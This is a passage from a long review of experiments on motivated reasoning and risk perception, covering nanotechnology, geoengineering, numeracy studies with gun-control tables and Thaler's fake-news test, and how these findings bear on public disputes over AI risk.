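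But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology cannot have reassured them about mad cow disease. More likely, something else made them both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology.

Individualism, one candidate, predicted familiarity with nanotechnology, as did being male, being white and having more education. The researchers estimated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualistic values had a 63% chance of knowing some or a lot about nanotechnology, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies first, so the pollsters "have been confusing cause with effect".

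The experiment partly supports him. If information produced approval, the two paragraphs should have made newcomers more favourable, but their average stayed at 2.51. However, two paragraphs are too little to show what years of reading, or a job in the industry, would do to someone's opinion. The same caution applies to any survey in which the people who use AI most fear it least, because they may have chosen to use it because they were never afraid of it.

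### Who speaks, and which use they mention

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts whose values participants could guess. Participants tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, the views of participants with different values moved closer together.

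Siding with a like-minded expert can make sense. Someone who can't assess the science has to trust somebody, and may reasonably expect an expert with similar values to worry about the same things. But shared values are weak evidence that an expert knows how nanoparticles affect the lungs.

In the other experiment, participants all read the same balanced information, but the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. When they emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When the researchers emphasised pollution monitoring, the pattern reversed. This resembles solution aversion, except that people liked or disliked a use of the technology rather than a remedy for its dangers.

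A use meant to appeal to everyone, in which companies made money by cleaning up the environment, failed to bring the groups together as the researchers had hoped. Descriptions of nanotechnology as a protection against frightening things, such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons, even made people think nanotechnology was riskier. The researchers suggest that people's fear of these things spread to the technology. A company that promotes AI as a defence against engineered plagues might likewise make AI seem riskier, though the experiment did not include AI.

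### Feelings and group loyalty

Before participants read the two paragraphs, their worldviews explained little. The best predictor of their opinions was how nanotechnology made them feel, which they rated from "very bad" to "very good". Based on Kahan and Rejeski's figures, this feeling accounted for about 11% of the variation in opinion after controlling for the other variables they measured. Individualism accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in the feeling.

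The affect heuristic would predict this, since it leads people to judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how much they like it. In 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that information about one changed beliefs about the other, but their estimate of the effect was imprecise. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment using the same materials with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain.

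Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a text that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits, and those who read that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risks. One of the four predictions, that describing the benefits as low would raise perceived risk, failed.

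The retest confirms that people link risks to benefits, but it doesn't prove that feelings are the reason. Efendic and colleagues point out that a less emotional process could produce the same results. For example, readers may assume that a text focused on a technology's dangers would have mentioned any large benefits.

Either way, the habit can distort both sides of the decision rule at once. Suppose a reader, Dana, puts p at 3% and otherwise agrees with Anna. The measure would prevent 12 units of harm and cost 18, so she opposes it. She then reads a sound report on AI's dangers that justifies raising p to 4%. The measure would now prevent 16 units, still less than it costs. But the report also leaves her with a low opinion of AI's benefits, though it didn't discuss them, and she lowers c, the measure's ordinary cost, from 10 to 7. The total cost falls to 15, and she supports the measure.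 An enthusiastic article about AI in medicine could push her the other way if it gave her good reasons to raise c and she also lowered p, which the article gave her no reason to do.

*Identity-protective cognition* is a different process, in which motivated reasoning protects a person's standing in a group by leading them to hold the group's beliefs. Suppose a shopkeeper lives in a town where almost everyone thinks climate change is a hoax. Her opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong would do her almost no harm, but she could lose friends and customers by disagreeing with her neighbours. She therefore has a strong motive, perhaps without being aware of it, to find their arguments convincing. The same would be true of a shopkeeper who doubted climate change in a town full of environmentalists.

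The affect heuristic does not depend on group membership. A person who belonged to no group could dislike the smell of a chemical and conclude that it was both dangerous and useless. The heuristic predicts a split between communities only if their feelings differ. Identity-protective cognition predicts that people will divide along group lines, but only on questions where an answer marks someone as a loyal or disloyal member.

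Feelings and values can influence judgment in sequence. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues expected people who knew little about nanotechnology to judge it by a quick feeling, and people who knew more to judge it by their values. The experiment's results fit that account and show that values affected how people responded to information. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone feared disapproval, so it does not establish whether loyalty to a group was the reason.

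The Cultural Cognition Project calls this way of forming beliefs "an integral component of human rationality" rather than a bias. That is a fair defence of the shopkeeper, who may be acting in her own interest by keeping her customers happy, but it doesn't make her belief about the climate any more accurate. If millions of people reason as she does, they can elect a government that acts on their mistaken belief.

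### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the environment on a large scale to offset some of the harm from climate change, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. It should appeal to people who admire industry and invention, whereas limits on emissions imply that industry has gone too far. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues used this contrast in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* to test whether news about a remedy affects how people judge the science of the problem. They recruited about 1,500 people each in the United States and England, and published the final results as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015).

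Each participant first read one of three invented news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide, and the pictures showed smoking chimneys and a "save the climate" banner. In another, the same scientists called for more investment in geoengineering. The third, the control, was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

Everyone then read the same climate study, which the researchers had assembled from real articles. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, and that the world would face risks for over a thousand years even if emissions stopped at once. Participants rated how convincing it was, whether its authors were biased and whether its computer models were reliable. The researchers combined these answers into one score for the study's validity.

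On average, the stories made no clear difference to this score, because people with different values reacted in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering rated the study 0.17 standard deviations more valid than those who had read about emission limits. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations less valid. The gap between the two types was therefore more than a third of a standard deviation smaller among people who had read about geoengineering. The effect appeared in both countries but was larger in the United States.

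About half of the narrowing thus came from people who believed the study less. If the study was sound, hierarchical individualists became more accurate and egalitarian communitarians became less accurate. Kahan and colleagues say they aimed to remove a source of hostility, not to win assent to any conclusion. That aim is reasonable, but a campaigner who measured only the gap between the groups could mistake agreement for accuracy.

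The reaction of egalitarian communitarians to geoengineering is useful evidence about solution aversion. Democrats had little reason to dislike the solutions in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, while geoengineering may be closer to a solution that people on the left oppose.

The gap was smaller in the group that read about geoengineering than in the group that read about emission limits, but about the same as in the group that read about traffic lights. In the United States, the story about emission limits had widened the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that emission limits divide people than that geoengineering unites them. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control group, because people usually hear about climate science during arguments over what to do. If those arguments are mostly about emission limits, talking about geoengineering as well could still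 narrow the gap.

The stories also had less influence on beliefs about climate change itself than on how people graded one piece of evidence. The gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians over how serious climate change is did not differ significantly between the three groups. This is understandable, since people had been hearing about climate change for years. Views of an unfamiliar danger might be easier to influence.

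Some scientists had feared that news of geoengineering would make people complacent about climate change. In the experiment, participants who read about geoengineering were instead slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations.

Andy Skuce objected to the premise in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization* (2015), an article on Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science. He argued that the invented story "bears no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering", or even to the opinions of its advocates. The researchers' summary describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits, but they also report that the scientists in the story called it a more effective alternative to stricter limits. This weakens the practical advice, because an honest news story would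 have to mention the dangers and limits of geoengineering, and might not have the same effect. It does not undermine the finding that a remedy can affect how people judge a study.

### How well the theory holds up

Researchers designed the worldview scales for Americans. *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, reports that the scales are less reliable and predict less in other countries. A British reader may find an American statement about welfare or equal rights odd, or see it as something most people agree on. The smaller effects in England could therefore mean that values matter less there, or only that the scales measured them less well.

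Lord wrote new scales for Britain and tested them on a representative sample of 1,533 people. The scores broadly predicted which risks people worried about, in the directions the theory implies. This partly answers the criticism, because the theory seems to apply outside the United States if researchers rewrite the questions.

It is harder to show that worldviews cause beliefs about risk. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read about geoengineering, but not to be individualists. Individualists may also differ from communitarians in the news they follow or how much they trust officials, and those differences could explain the results. Lord tried to get around this problem in an experiment with 594 people by reminding some of them of death and exposing them to egalitarian ideas. Neither their worldview scores nor their views of risk changed. The experiment therefore provides little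 evidence either way, because it could test the effect of worldviews only if it changed them.

Critics also complain that worldviews explain little of the variation in what people fear, and the nanotechnology figures support this. Kahan's theory can account for it, since it predicts that values matter little until people learn enough to see which side suits them. The researchers added that the effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, where people choose sources they already agree with. They warned that nanotechnology might become as divisive as nuclear power. Almost two decades later, it has not become nearly that partisan.

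Other researchers have challenged the claim that information polarizes people. In their studies of climate change, scientific information does not usually backfire, and belief in human-caused warming has grown along with awareness that scientists agree about it. Kahan and colleagues can accept some of this, because they regard culturally divisive risks as exceptions. On most questions, they say, ordinary people of every outlook follow the best evidence. Christiansen and Hallsson list several risks that do not divide Americans by culture, including artificial sweeteners, radiation from mobile phones and genetically modified food. They report that people who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts about these risks, whatever their worldview.

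A large retest since 2020 supported the affect heuristic, though one prediction failed. The nanotechnology and geoengineering results described here, however, each come from a single experiment, and the nanotechnology effects are so small that repeating the experiment with a few thousand informed participants could easily overturn them.

Even if those results are correct, they do not show which new technologies will divide people. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus*, acknowledge that feelings and group values together cannot explain why so few risks become controversial. The history of each dispute seems to matter. Christiansen and Hallsson note that global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s, and that the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, became divisive only after its manufacturer made a series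 of mistakes. A survey of worldviews could suggest which side people would take in a dispute over AI, but not whether such a dispute would arise.

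## Is it really motivated reasoning? The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

The nanotechnology and geoengineering experiments had no right answers. Nobody could say how valid a participant should have found the climate study, so the researchers could only compare groups with one another. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), probably the best-known test of politically motivated reasoning, gave people a problem with a right answer and checked whether their politics affected who solved it.

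### The table

In spring 2013, 1,111 American adults each read about one invented study and its results. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes. Doctors had given it to one group of patients but not to another, and counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
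| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. They had to decide whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than patients who did not.

Comparing recovery rates shows that patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who did not use it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One shortcut is to compare the 223 patients who got better with the cream to the 75 who used it and did not, a ratio of about three to one. This ignores the patients who went without the cream, most of whom also got better. The other is to compare the 223 to the 107 who got better without the cream, a ratio of about two to one. This ignores that far more patients used the cream than went without it.

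Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants on each topic, which reversed the right answer.

| Topic | What 223 and 107 count | What 75 and 21 count | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | rashes that got better | rashes that got worse | the cream does harm |
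| Skin cream | rashes that got worse | rashes that got better | the cream helps |
| Gun ban | cities where crime fell | cities where crime rose | crime is more likely to rise with a ban |
| Gun ban | cities where crime rose | cities where crime fell | crime is more likely to fall with a ban |

All four versions use the same arithmetic, so if people do worse on the gun-control versions than on the skin-cream ones, harder arithmetic cannot be the reason.

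Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. When asked to interpret the table, 59% chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem.

Politics made no meaningful difference to the skin-cream answers. On guns, liberal Democrats did better when the right answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the right answer was that it increased crime. Surprisingly, this effect was larger among more numerate people. Among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the right answer supported were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it contradicted. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

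Kahan and colleagues call this *motivated numeracy* and attribute it to skilled people checking their work selectively. Suppose a numerate Democrat sees the version in which a glance at the table suggests that the ban raises crime. She dislikes that answer, so she works out the rates and finds that the ban reduces crime. In the opposite version, a glance suggests that the ban works, and she stops there. A less numerate Democrat may also recheck an unwelcome answer, but cannot find the mistake. The researchers' estimates fit this explanation. When the right answer was welcome, high numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 32 points among Democrats and 21 among Republicans. When it was unwelcome, the gains were 11 and 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

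If this is correct, teaching people statistics could deepen the dispute over AI, and professional AI analysts might be among its most biased participants. But the claim rests on a 20-point difference between the two gaps, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Whether the bias exists, and whether skill makes it worse

Researchers who repeated the experiment have mostly confirmed that politics biases people's answers. They have found much less support for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse.

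Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found the bias but did not find that numeracy increased it. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. This suggests that numeracy helps when people are prompted to use it. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that such failures to replicate might come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

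Larger studies have not supported the claim. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that Persson and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance, tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the bias. Yu and Opfer also found no such tendency when they sorted 1,000 Americans by their politics, though right-leaning participants still did relatively better when the data showed crime rising.

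*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) best answers the complaint about samples. The researchers tested 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, after one of the original authors had agreed that it was representative enough. Each participant saw the original four numbers, presented as the results of a study on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

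Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy almost exactly as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, a welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half. Motivated numeracy predicts the opposite, but only about 470 people saw that topic, so the reversal may be chance. The results for taxes came closest to the original pattern, but that effect could also have been chance.

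Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the effect of numeracy, six that did not, and three, including Persson's, that had mixed results. One of the six, Maguire, Persson and colleagues, tested 1,114 people on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) and found no political bias. This is surprising because Americans were arguing bitterly about these topics at the time, and it means that people do not always read evidence on heated public disputes with bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) did find clear bias. Numerate participants judged its two invented studies more evenly than others did, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how strongly people leaned towards answers that suited their attitudes.

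The bias is therefore probably real but modest on many political topics, and numerate people are probably no more prone to it than others. The 9-point gap isn't directly comparable with Kahan's gaps of 25 and 45 points, because his estimates describe fairly firm partisans. Still, anyone who dismisses an AI researcher's p on the grounds that clever people are better at fooling themselves is relying on a finding that has mostly failed to replicate.

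### Left and right

Campbell and Kay's experiments could not show whether the left and right are equally biased, because each side faced a different problem. The table avoids this difficulty because both sides do the same calculation, and the researcher can reverse the correct answer by swapping two headings.

Guay and Johnston (2022) used it to test the asymmetry hypothesis, which holds that conservatives are less open than liberals to information that conflicts with their politics. Some psychologists think this is true, but many experiments find the two groups about equally biased. Guay and Johnston gave Americans the table with questions about abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. In a second experiment, they asked other people to judge the quality of a study, including whether its sample was big enough. They found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis" and no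 sign that people with a strong need for firm answers were more biased.

Their result held up when Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) independently reran the analysis in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. A difference in mathematical ability could have hidden a difference in bias, but Democrats and Republicans scored almost the same on a short maths test. The results also hardly changed when the researchers kept only people whose party matched their ideology, or when they added or removed control variables such as age and education. The only mistake they found was two answers in the wrong order in the codebook. Their tables suggest that numeracy strengthened the bias when they sorted people by party or ideology, but not when they sorted them by position on the issue. This may be why Stagnaro and colleagues count the study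 as mixed on the effect of skill.

Briggs and colleagues reused the original data, so their check tests the analysis but not whether other people or topics would give the same result. Two sides can also be equally biased without being equally wrong about a particular fact. For AI, the finding mainly means that nobody can assume people who dismiss AI risk, or people who dismiss the risks of intervening, reason worse because of the kind of people they are.

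### Prior beliefs

A 9-point gap shows that how people read a table correlates with their politics, but not that wanting a particular answer caused the difference. Democrats and Republicans also expect gun laws to have different effects, and in 2020 Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that researchers had confused the influence of identity with that of such prior beliefs.

Relying on prior beliefs can be sensible even in arithmetic. A shopper who adds up her weekly groceries and gets £4,000 will add them up again, but she won't if she gets £85, even though she doesn't care which total is right. Likewise, a participant who has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime should suspect a mistake when a quick look at the table suggests the opposite. She will check surprising answers and accept expected ones, which is the pattern Kahan and colleagues attributed to a wish to protect her identity.

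Their own data contain a hint of this. Participants with average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it decreased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to fail. If so, expectation alone shifted answers about as much as partisanship did among the less numerate.

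Yu and Opfer found stronger support for the objection when they grouped participants by their prior beliefs instead of by party. More numerate participants were more accurate than less numerate ones when the data agreed with their beliefs, and less accurate when it did not. This happened with skin cream as well as guns. About 57% of participants had expected a new cream to make rashes worse, and presumably few of them had a social reason to hold on to that belief. But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and their participants were right only 49.9% of the time overall, about what guessing would produce.

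The evidence on the other side comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, who controlled for prior beliefs about each topic. An answer that suited participants' politics still raised accuracy by 8.1 points, down slightly from 9.3 without that control. Priors separately added 6 points. Survey answers are a crude measure of beliefs, so priors may also explain some of the remaining 8 points, but the measure would have to be very bad for them to explain all of it.

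### Trust in the source

Outside the laboratory, people usually get a report instead of a table of clean results, and they have to decide how far to believe the people who wrote it. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviews research on why Americans disagree about climate change. It argues that motivated reasoning explains the evidence no better than the possibility that people want to be accurate but "vary in what they consider to be credible evidence".

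Differences in trust alone can drive two people's estimates far apart. Suppose Elena and Felix both put p, the chance of an AI catastrophe, at 10%, and neither prefers one answer to the other. A safety institute then publishes a report that a new AI model is dangerous. Elena considers the institute careful, and thinks it would have an 80% chance of publishing such a report if a catastrophe were coming and a 20% chance if not. By Bayes' rule, her p rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Felix thinks the institute raises the alarm about nearly everything, and puts those chances at 95% and 80%. His p rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72), or 12%, which is 19 points below Elena's.

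If the institute had instead reported that the model was safe, Elena's p would have fallen to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) and Felix's to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.18), both of which are 2.7%. Felix has good reason to be impressed, since reassurance from an institute he considers alarmist is strong evidence. But an observer who didn't know his opinion of the institute would see him dismiss bad news and readily accept good news, and would probably diagnose wishful thinking.

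People read evidence differently depending on who presents it, even on nonpolitical topics. In *Beware of vested interests*, 293 participants worked through a similar table about chocolate milk. When the speaker was a chocolate milk lobbyist, the odds of reading the table correctly were more than twice as high when he argued for the product as when he argued against it. Perhaps the sales pitch made people suspicious enough to check. When the speaker was a scientist or a health insurer's spokesman, it made no clear difference which side he argued.

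Trust is not a complete defence, because motivated reasoning can affect whom people trust. Felix's 80% is a factual claim that the institute would raise the alarm about four out of five harmless models. If it has cleared 15 of the last 20 models it tested, he needs a good explanation for his figure or a large revision to it. He should also ask whether he would be as suspicious of a think tank that warned every year that AI regulation was about to end in tyranny. Elena should be as patient with the think tank as she is with the institute, or give a reason for thinking its record is worse.

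### What a remedy reveals about the speaker

Trust could also explain why, in the climate experiment, 22% of Republicans accepted a warming forecast after reading about regulation, but 55% did after reading about a free-market policy. Someone who proposes regulation is probably on the left. A Republican who thinks the left exaggerates climate change therefore has a reason to discount a forecast that comes with such a proposal, whatever he feels about regulation itself.

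The safety institute example shows that this could have a large effect. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the institute and gives it Elena's level of trust. If its report only describes the danger, her p rises to 31%. If the report also demands a licensing agency, she may decide that its authors are campaigners and give them Felix's level of trust, in which case her p rises only to 12%. She would then look like a textbook case of solution aversion, even though she may have no objection to licences.

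*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) provides evidence that people judge a message by the speaker's other opinions. American participants read a speaker's argument for joining a Pacific trade agreement, and some also read the same speaker's position on abortion. Those who disagreed with that position were 13 percentage points less likely to support the agreement than people who had read only about trade. The effect disappeared when the two messages came from different speakers, so it depended on what the abortion message revealed about the person giving the trade advice. When Bonomi described the speaker as non-partisan, an anti-abortion message still lowered support for the agreement by more than 11 points among participants who favoured abortion rights. This makes it unlikely that they were just guessing the speaker's party.

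But Bonomi's results do not fit the simple trust explanation either. If people take a shared view on abortion as a sign that a speaker is reliable, agreeing about abortion should have made the trade argument more persuasive. It did not, though disagreeing made the argument less persuasive. Bonomi attributes this to a hostility towards the other side that goes beyond an assessment of reliability. The experiments measured support for policies, not beliefs about dangers, so they are only a guide to what happened in the climate study.

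A modified climate experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would attribute the forecast to one source and the policy to another, and tell participants that the forecasters had no part in the proposal. If Republicans still doubted the forecast more when the policy was regulation, the remedy itself would be a more plausible cause. If the gap closed, most of the apparent solution aversion was distrust of the speaker. The experiment would also test the advice that scientists who describe the dangers of AI should leave the remedy to somebody else.

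### Thaler's test

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) removes both prior beliefs and reputation from the experiment. A participant first gives a numerical answer to a factual question, such as one about crime during Barack Obama's presidency. She has to choose her median, the number she thinks is as likely to be too low as too high. She then gets a message that the true answer is higher than her number, or that it is lower. The message comes from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. She doesn't know which one sent it, and has to estimate the chance that it was True News.

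An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from the message. Suppose the message is "higher". True News would send it if the answer were higher, and Fake News would send it if the answer were lower. She has just said that each has a 50% chance. The message is therefore equally likely from either source, so she should not change her estimate.

Strong prior beliefs do not change this, because each message is tailored to the recipient's own estimate. Someone who thinks crime soared under Obama will give a high number, and the message is only about whether the true number is higher than hers. She also can't rely on a source's reputation, because the two sources have no reputation beyond the rule each one follows.

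Thaler ran the test online with about 1,000 Americans, on nine political topics that included climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. Participants thought that messages favourable to their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than unfavourable ones, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages on three neutral questions less than favourable political messages but more than unfavourable ones. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

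On topics where participants had a motive, the bias also led them to trust false messages that reinforced an error more than true messages that would have corrected it. Although the messages contained no information, they polarised participants, who were more likely to revise their answers away from the average view than towards it.

Thaler describes the bias by adding a term to Bayes' rule. Written in logarithms of the odds that a message is true, the rule becomes

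log odds after = log odds before + log(strength of the evidence) + φ × m

Here m is how much more attractive the person finds a world where the message is true than one where it is false, and φ is how strongly that preference affects their belief. For an unbiased person, φ is zero. In Thaler's test the evidence term is zero, so any change in belief must come from the last term.

A 9-point gap implies an average bias, φ × m, of about 0.18 for a welcome message, if people start at 50% and welcome and unwelcome messages move them equally. Wanting the message to be true then has the same effect as evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the message is true as if it is false. The trial that raised Anna's estimate of p earlier was three times as likely if a catastrophe was coming, so it would take six pushes of 1.2 times each, in the same direction, to match it. Motivated reasoning this strong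 would rarely overwhelm good evidence, but it could easily determine what people believe when the evidence is weak and they hear about it every day.

### Adapting the test to AI

Thaler's design would suit the dispute over AI because it can test both camps in the same way. The questions in the version below are invented for illustration.

| Question | Message welcome to people who dismiss AI risk | Message welcome to people who dismiss intervention risk |
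|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 runs of a named safety test did an AI model deceive its testers? | lower | higher |
| Of 100 emergency laws on a named list, how many were still in force ten years later? | higher | lower |
| How many of 100 named rivers are longer than 1,000 kilometres? | neither | neither |

Suppose that in this version Elena wants AI regulated and Felix does not. Elena guesses that the model deceived its testers in 30 runs, and Felix guesses 5. Each then reads that the true number is higher than their guess. If Elena puts the chance that this is true at 55% and Felix puts it at 45%, they are equally biased. We can tell this without deciding whose guess was more reasonable. On the emergency laws, Felix would find "higher" easier to believe than Elena would.

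Felix might also show a bias on only one of the questions. If he distrusted bad news about AI models but judged messages about emergency laws fairly, his motive would probably be a hope that the technology is safe, or a financial stake in it, more than a fear of the state. Fear of the state would probably be the stronger motive for someone who judged the AI messages fairly but distrusted any suggestion that emergency laws expire.

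The experiment doesn't need to be large. Thaler's standard error was 0.6 points, based on roughly 9,000 judgments, about nine from each participant. If 200 people in each camp answered four questions on AI and four on intervention, and their judgments varied as much as those in Thaler's study, the standard error would be about 2 points for each camp on each subject. That is small enough to detect a 9-point bias easily.

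Researchers could not use the design on p or q directly, because nobody knows the true answer, so no source could be reliably right or wrong about it. They could only test how people judge the facts that go into those estimates. They would also have to make sure that participants gave their medians. Thaler found that mistakes of this kind did not explain the original results, but they may be more common with AI. Someone might think the model probably deceived its testers in 2 runs but might have done so in 80, and give 20 as a compromise. They would then have good reason to find the message "lower" more believable, but saying so would look like bias. The researchers could prevent this by asking participants whether the truth is as likely to be above their number as below it, and letting them adjust the number until they say yes.

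## Prior attitudes and judgments of AI: an experiment in Germany and surveys elsewhere

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted the skin-cream table for two online experiments in Germany, replacing the cream with AI. They tested whether people misread unwelcome results about AI, and whether feelings about the technology or views on regulating it caused any such errors.

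### Parking permits, self-driving cars and prisoners

The first experiment, with 1,692 people, was about residents' parking permits. Clerks had supposedly processed some applications and an AI system the others, and participants had to decide which did better. One version of the table they saw had these numbers, but not the last column.

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
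|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI system | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The AI system did better here, though the clerks had more satisfied applicants in total. In another version, the researchers swapped the rows of numbers so that the clerks did better.

The second experiment, with 2,464 people, covered two more uses of AI. One table showed the number of test drives with and without a dangerous fault for conventional and self-driving cars, using the same four numbers as the skin-cream problem. The other compared how well psychiatrists and an AI program predicted which prisoners would not commit another serious crime after early release.

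Some participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers about permits and cars, so people who liked AI were not simply better or worse at the arithmetic.

Before showing any table, Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes to AI with an established questionnaire. It gives one score for positive attitudes, such as being impressed by AI, and another for negative ones, such as finding it sinister. They also wrote several statements about state regulation, but people answered these so inconsistently that the main analysis used only one, which called for stricter government regulation of AI. The effects below are differences from the group with neutral labels.

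| Use of AI | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of wanting stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | about 20 points more accurate when the right answer was very welcome, over 20 points less when it was very unwelcome | none clear |
| Self-driving cars | similarly strong | slight and uncertain |
| Predicting reoffending | less accurate when the answer was unwelcome, no clear effect when it was welcome | up to 15 points less accurate when the answer was unwelcome, no clear effect when it was welcome |

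The 20-point effects apply to people at the extremes of the attitude scale, so people with moderate views were less biased.

The weak results for regulation depend partly on the wording. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were clearly larger. A single survey answer is a crude measure of someone's politics, so the experiment does not show that politics is irrelevant. It also did not test solution aversion, because the tables proposed no remedies.

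### Wishes and expectations

Only 52% of participants solved the parking problem, compared with 66% for the car problem and 61% for the reoffending problem. If many people were guessing, their attitudes could have affected their answers even if no one misread the numbers.

Suppose that out of 100 people who like AI, 10 work out the rates and 90 guess. With neutral labels, half of the guessers are right, so 55 people answer correctly. With the real labels, 65 of the 90 guess that the AI system did better, because they think AI is usually good at such tasks. Then 75 people answer correctly if the AI system did better, but only 35 if the clerks did. The real labels therefore produce a 20-point effect in each direction, even though the guessers only relied on what they already believed.

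The neutral labels can't rule this out, because nobody has expectations about Municipality A. The questionnaire can't either, because people who expect AI to make errors and people who just find it creepy both get high negative scores. Hemesath and Tepe accept that participants may have treated the tables as claims to weigh against what they already believed. They suggest attributing the tables to an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. That would show how much trust matters, but separating wishes from expectations would require something like Thaler's design.

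The experiment covered everyday systems whose successes and failures people can count. It did not cover catastrophe, so its results may not carry over to beliefs about catastrophic risk. Someone who fears that AI will soon outsmart its makers should expect it to do routine tasks, such as processing parking permits, very well. A high p (the chance of an AI catastrophe) can therefore go with a high opinion of AI's abilities.

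### Faith in AI without a motive

People can also overrate AI when they gain nothing from doing so. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave participants a version of Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the system had predicted they would take Box B alone. The contents of Box B could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

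In the first study, 41% of participants left the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined what was in Box B. In a larger second study, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. The whole project involved 1,305 people.

Leaving the dollar and taking only Box B can be reasonable for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the system predicted. For that person, if the prediction has a chance *a* of being right, taking only Box B is worth 3*a* dollars and taking both boxes is worth *a* + 4(1 − *a*), or 4 − 3*a*. Leaving the dollar is better only if *a* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the system's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and the study had no working prediction system.

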